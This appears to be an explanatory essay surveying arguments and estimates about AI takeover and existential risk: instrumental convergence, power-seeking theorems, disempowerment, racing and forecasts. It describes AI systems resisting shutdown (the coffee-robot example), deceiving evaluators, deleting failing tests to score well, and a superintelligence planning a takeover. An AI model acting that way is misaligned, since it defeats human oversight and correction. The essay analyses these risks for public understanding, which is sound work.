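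The orthogonality thesis also doesn't establish which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as if they had shown it to be probable. Heylighen notes that in living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival and growth. AI systems don't share that history, but they learn from text full of human values. Any argument that their goals will differ from ours therefore has to be based on how developers train them.

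### What training produces

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. Several different goals might lead to the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants. It gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, and that taste was useful until people invented junk food.

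MIRI distinguishes two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. In a failure of outer alignment, developers choose a bad goal. In a failure of inner alignment, they choose a good one but the system acquires a different one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes small examples of both. A program rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful.

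Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophes, because the programs were very simple and language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against older stories in which a machine takes a careless instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, because, as MIRI says, a system can pass an ethics test without having human values.

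Recent tests give some support to MIRI's worry. AI agents sometimes cheat to get a good score, for example by deleting a test that their program fails instead of fixing the program. Some models have also misled the people evaluating them. The models often understand their instructions, so understanding alone doesn't solve the problem. But cheating on a task is very different from having a lasting goal of one's own, let alone being willing to disempower humanity for it. In some experiments, researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves. These experiments show that a model can conceal a goal, but not that models develop such goals in ordinary training.

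Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Suppose a trustworthy system has a 99 percent chance of passing all of a company's safety tests, and a deceptive system that can recognise tests has a 90 percent chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that the system is trustworthy only from 50 to about 52 percent after it passes. Tests that a deceptive system couldn't recognise, or ways of examining its internal workings, would provide much stronger evidence.

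MIRI also argues that developers will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they can safely learn from mistakes only while their systems are too weak to take over. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of this view compares developers to people raising a dragon. However slowly it grows, what they learn from the baby has to work on an adult that can burn down the city. If 24 relevant things change as the dragon grows, and its keepers notice 12 of them early and correctly imagine another 6, the remaining 6 will still surprise them.

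A critic in the same discussion replies that a difference between testing and real use matters only if it affects the thing being tested. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This seems right about most differences. The dangerous exception is a system that behaves well only because people could stop it, since that reason disappears once the system is too powerful to stop. The critic also thinks a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived.

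### Why many goals would favour power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to behave alike in some ways, because staying in operation, keeping the same goal, improving oneself and acquiring resources are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom developed this idea, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

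Suppose a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee succeeds 95 percent of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 85.5 percent. Disabling the switch raises that to 95 percent, so the robot would disable it even without an instinct for survival.

Thorstad argues that an existential catastrophe requires much more than power being useful to an agent. An agent may not seek power even if it would help the agent reach its goals, and an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

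In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, keeping more options open tends to be the best choice under most possible reward functions. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down, which leads to one permanent state, and staying on, which lets it choose any of three others and remain there. If the four states have different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible arrangements. In the rest, an agent that cares enough about the future does better by staying on.

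Thorstad raises three objections to using this result as evidence of catastrophe:

- Avoiding shutdown is a long way from seizing control of the world, and the proof doesn't cover the extra steps.
- The count depends on how one describes the options. Replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of nine connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep forever. Dreamland now contains the best of the twelve states in three quarters of the arrangements, so "most" agents should retire there. If a sensible agent would see all nine as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
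- Shuffled rewards may have little to do with the goals that training produces. If someone shuffled Thorstad's values, he might prefer robbing an old lady to helping her cross the street, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way.

These are strong objections to the theorem as evidence about real AI systems, but the informal argument is harder to dismiss. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, and an AI system that gave no weight to human welfare would lack those values. The risk also doesn't depend on most systems seeking catastrophic power, because one sufficiently capable system might be enough. But Thorstad is right that the argument requires more than slight misalignment. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument needs evidence that training could go badly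 wrong in a very capable system, and so far that evidence is mostly indirect.

### What disempowerment would mean

Bales argues that even if AI systems gained a great deal of power, humans wouldn't automatically lose theirs. A person who develops a cure for cancer, for example, may become rich and influential while making everyone else better able to live as they want.

Bales separates three kinds of human disempowerment. Under domination, AI systems illegitimately control what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. An AI system that employed people and restricted a few dangerous technologies might control a lot of human activity without ruining anyone's daily life. Disenfranchisement could still be an existential catastrophe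 if it were permanent, even if people lived comfortably.

Bales also suggests that AI might be most likely to seize control over people when its abilities are intermediate. A weak system couldn't dominate people, and a very strong one might neither need their labour nor fear them. Even a system in between might prefer trade to force, because fighting is risky and humans would have other AI systems on their side. However, Bales acknowledges that a far more capable system might change the world in ways that endanger people, and would have less reason to avoid harming them if they had nothing to offer.

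### Whether it would have a reason to kill us

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could cause human extinction without wanting people dead, just as builders clear a construction site without hating the crabgrass. Many people find extinction implausible because a superintelligence would gain nothing by exterminating humanity, but MIRI gives three reasons to expect it. People depend on land, air and sunlight that a system could use for something else. They might threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals. And rapidly growing industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

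The third reason can be roughly checked. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Machines that started at humanity's current power use and doubled their use every month would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 months. If their energy came from sources other than sunlight reaching Earth, the extra heat would be lethal long before then. But nobody has built industrial machinery that can reproduce itself nearly this fast, so the calculation shows only how quickly such growth would become dangerous.

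MIRI argues that comparative advantage wouldn't give a superintelligence a reason to keep people alive and trade with them if it could gain more by taking what they have. After the car arrived, people slaughtered many surplus horses instead of continuing to trade with them.

A better reason for hope is that a superintelligence could spare humanity while giving up very little. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could build in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But this helps only if the system places some value on people. Early on, before it could easily use resources in space, Earth's would also be the most convenient. Training on human writing might well lead a system to value people slightly. If so, extinction would be less likely than permanent disempowerment, because the system could value people enough to keep them alive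 but not enough to let them decide anything.

### Multiplying the premises

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070 by giving each step of a similar argument a probability. For each step, he assumed that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
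| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. AI progress alone would justify a change of about that size, because if the first two steps are now certain and the probabilities of the others stay the same, the product is 9.9 percent.

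Multiplying the probabilities of each step makes it easy to see where people disagree, but the result can depend heavily on how the argument is divided. A cautious person who gives each of six steps an 80 percent chance gets a total of 26 percent. If the same person splits every step in two and gives each half 80 percent, the total falls to 7 percent. People can also easily forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps are true. If alignment has proved very hard, for example, systems that seek power are probably more common.

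Another objection is that the product covers only one of many routes to catastrophe. People might use an obedient AI to seize power permanently, or humanity might lose its influence gradually. If three independent routes each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent. The same applies within a single step. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare several ways of taking over, of which only one has to work. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 65 percent. Real plans wouldn't be independent, because a failed attempt would alert people, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one detailed scenario will usually underestimate the total risk.

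### The risk from racing

Developers who accept much of this argument may still try to build superintelligence because they expect a rival to build it if they don't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of such a race between the United States and China: the rival might win, the competition might start a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build.

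War could start in several ways. Governments might let AI make nuclear decisions to save time, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A country might also attack early if it feared that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines or block its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this, but a government could still attack out of fear.

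A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why competitors may take more risk than either wants. Suppose careful development has a 5 percent chance of disaster and rushed development has a 20 percent chance. Each competitor values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 40 and disaster at 0. If both choose the same approach, each is equally likely to win. If only one rushes, it finishes first. The table gives the average value to one competitor.

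| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 66.5 | 32 |
| Rush | 80 | 56 |

Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so both rush and end up with 56 instead of 66.5. If rushing instead has a 50 percent chance of disaster, rushing against a careful rival is worth only 50, so each side would prefer to be careful if it trusted the other to be careful too. In this example, being careful becomes the better response to a careful rival once the risk from rushing passes about a third. A treaty is therefore easier to keep if both governments believe the danger is large, and it also helps if they can check what the other is doing.

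Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should put safety first, both on its own and with others, and avoid provoking a race to superintelligence. They say China doesn't yet appear determined to race, but in 2024 a U.S. congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The case for putting safety first would be weaker if China were already racing in secret, but a lead may be hard to keep in any case. In the interview with Patel, Christiano argues that AI labs should stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American labs would then be unable to slow down even if their own systems were going wrong.

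### Recent estimates

In November 2026, Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals make the important decisions, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the U.S. military. In the interview with Patel, he gives any single current method no more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

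*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the one-year estimate, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the three-year estimate, which assumes that AI labs don't take proactive steps. Christiano gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. Dividing the one-year estimate of about 10 percent by that chance suggests that, if such a system existed, the chance of a takeover that year would be roughly 30 percent.

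Others give much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. Bales notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

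| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover within one year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover within three years, without proactive steps | Near 50% |
| MIRI | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | More than 90% |

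The estimates aren't directly comparable, because a takeover might leave most people alive. According to the headline of Wells's article, AI will "probably kill most of us", but at the start of the lecture Christiano said only that it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die. The lower figures also predate most of the progress that changed people's minds about timing. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences to check forecasts against, and the same expert can give very different answers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with LeCun, has called a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable and has also put the existential threat above 50 percent.

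The disagreement seems to be more about empirical questions than about values. For *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agreed about current AI, but disagreed about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. The result suggests that better evidence could narrow the disagreement, though the guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample.

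### The political critique

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects to the whole discussion and calls executives' warnings "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan argues that the people who warn most loudly are often building the systems, and that talk of catastrophe makes them seem like indispensable guardians who need huge investment and little regulation. O'Sullivan also argues that the public pays less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance, and points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

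This is a good reason to be suspicious of executives who warn about superintelligence while raising money to build it. It doesn't show that the warnings are false, and it doesn't apply to many of the people who make them. MIRI wants to ban the companies' most ambitious product. It says their safety work often seems to serve as a "fig leaf" to ward off regulation, which is close to O'Sullivan's complaint. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about the danger since then.

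O'Sullivan's argument about attention is stronger, because legislators have limited time and present harms have identifiable victims. But some measures would help with both problems. A law that let independent inspectors examine AI systems and required companies to report serious incidents could protect warehouse workers now, and would also give governments better evidence about whether more capable systems were becoming dangerous.
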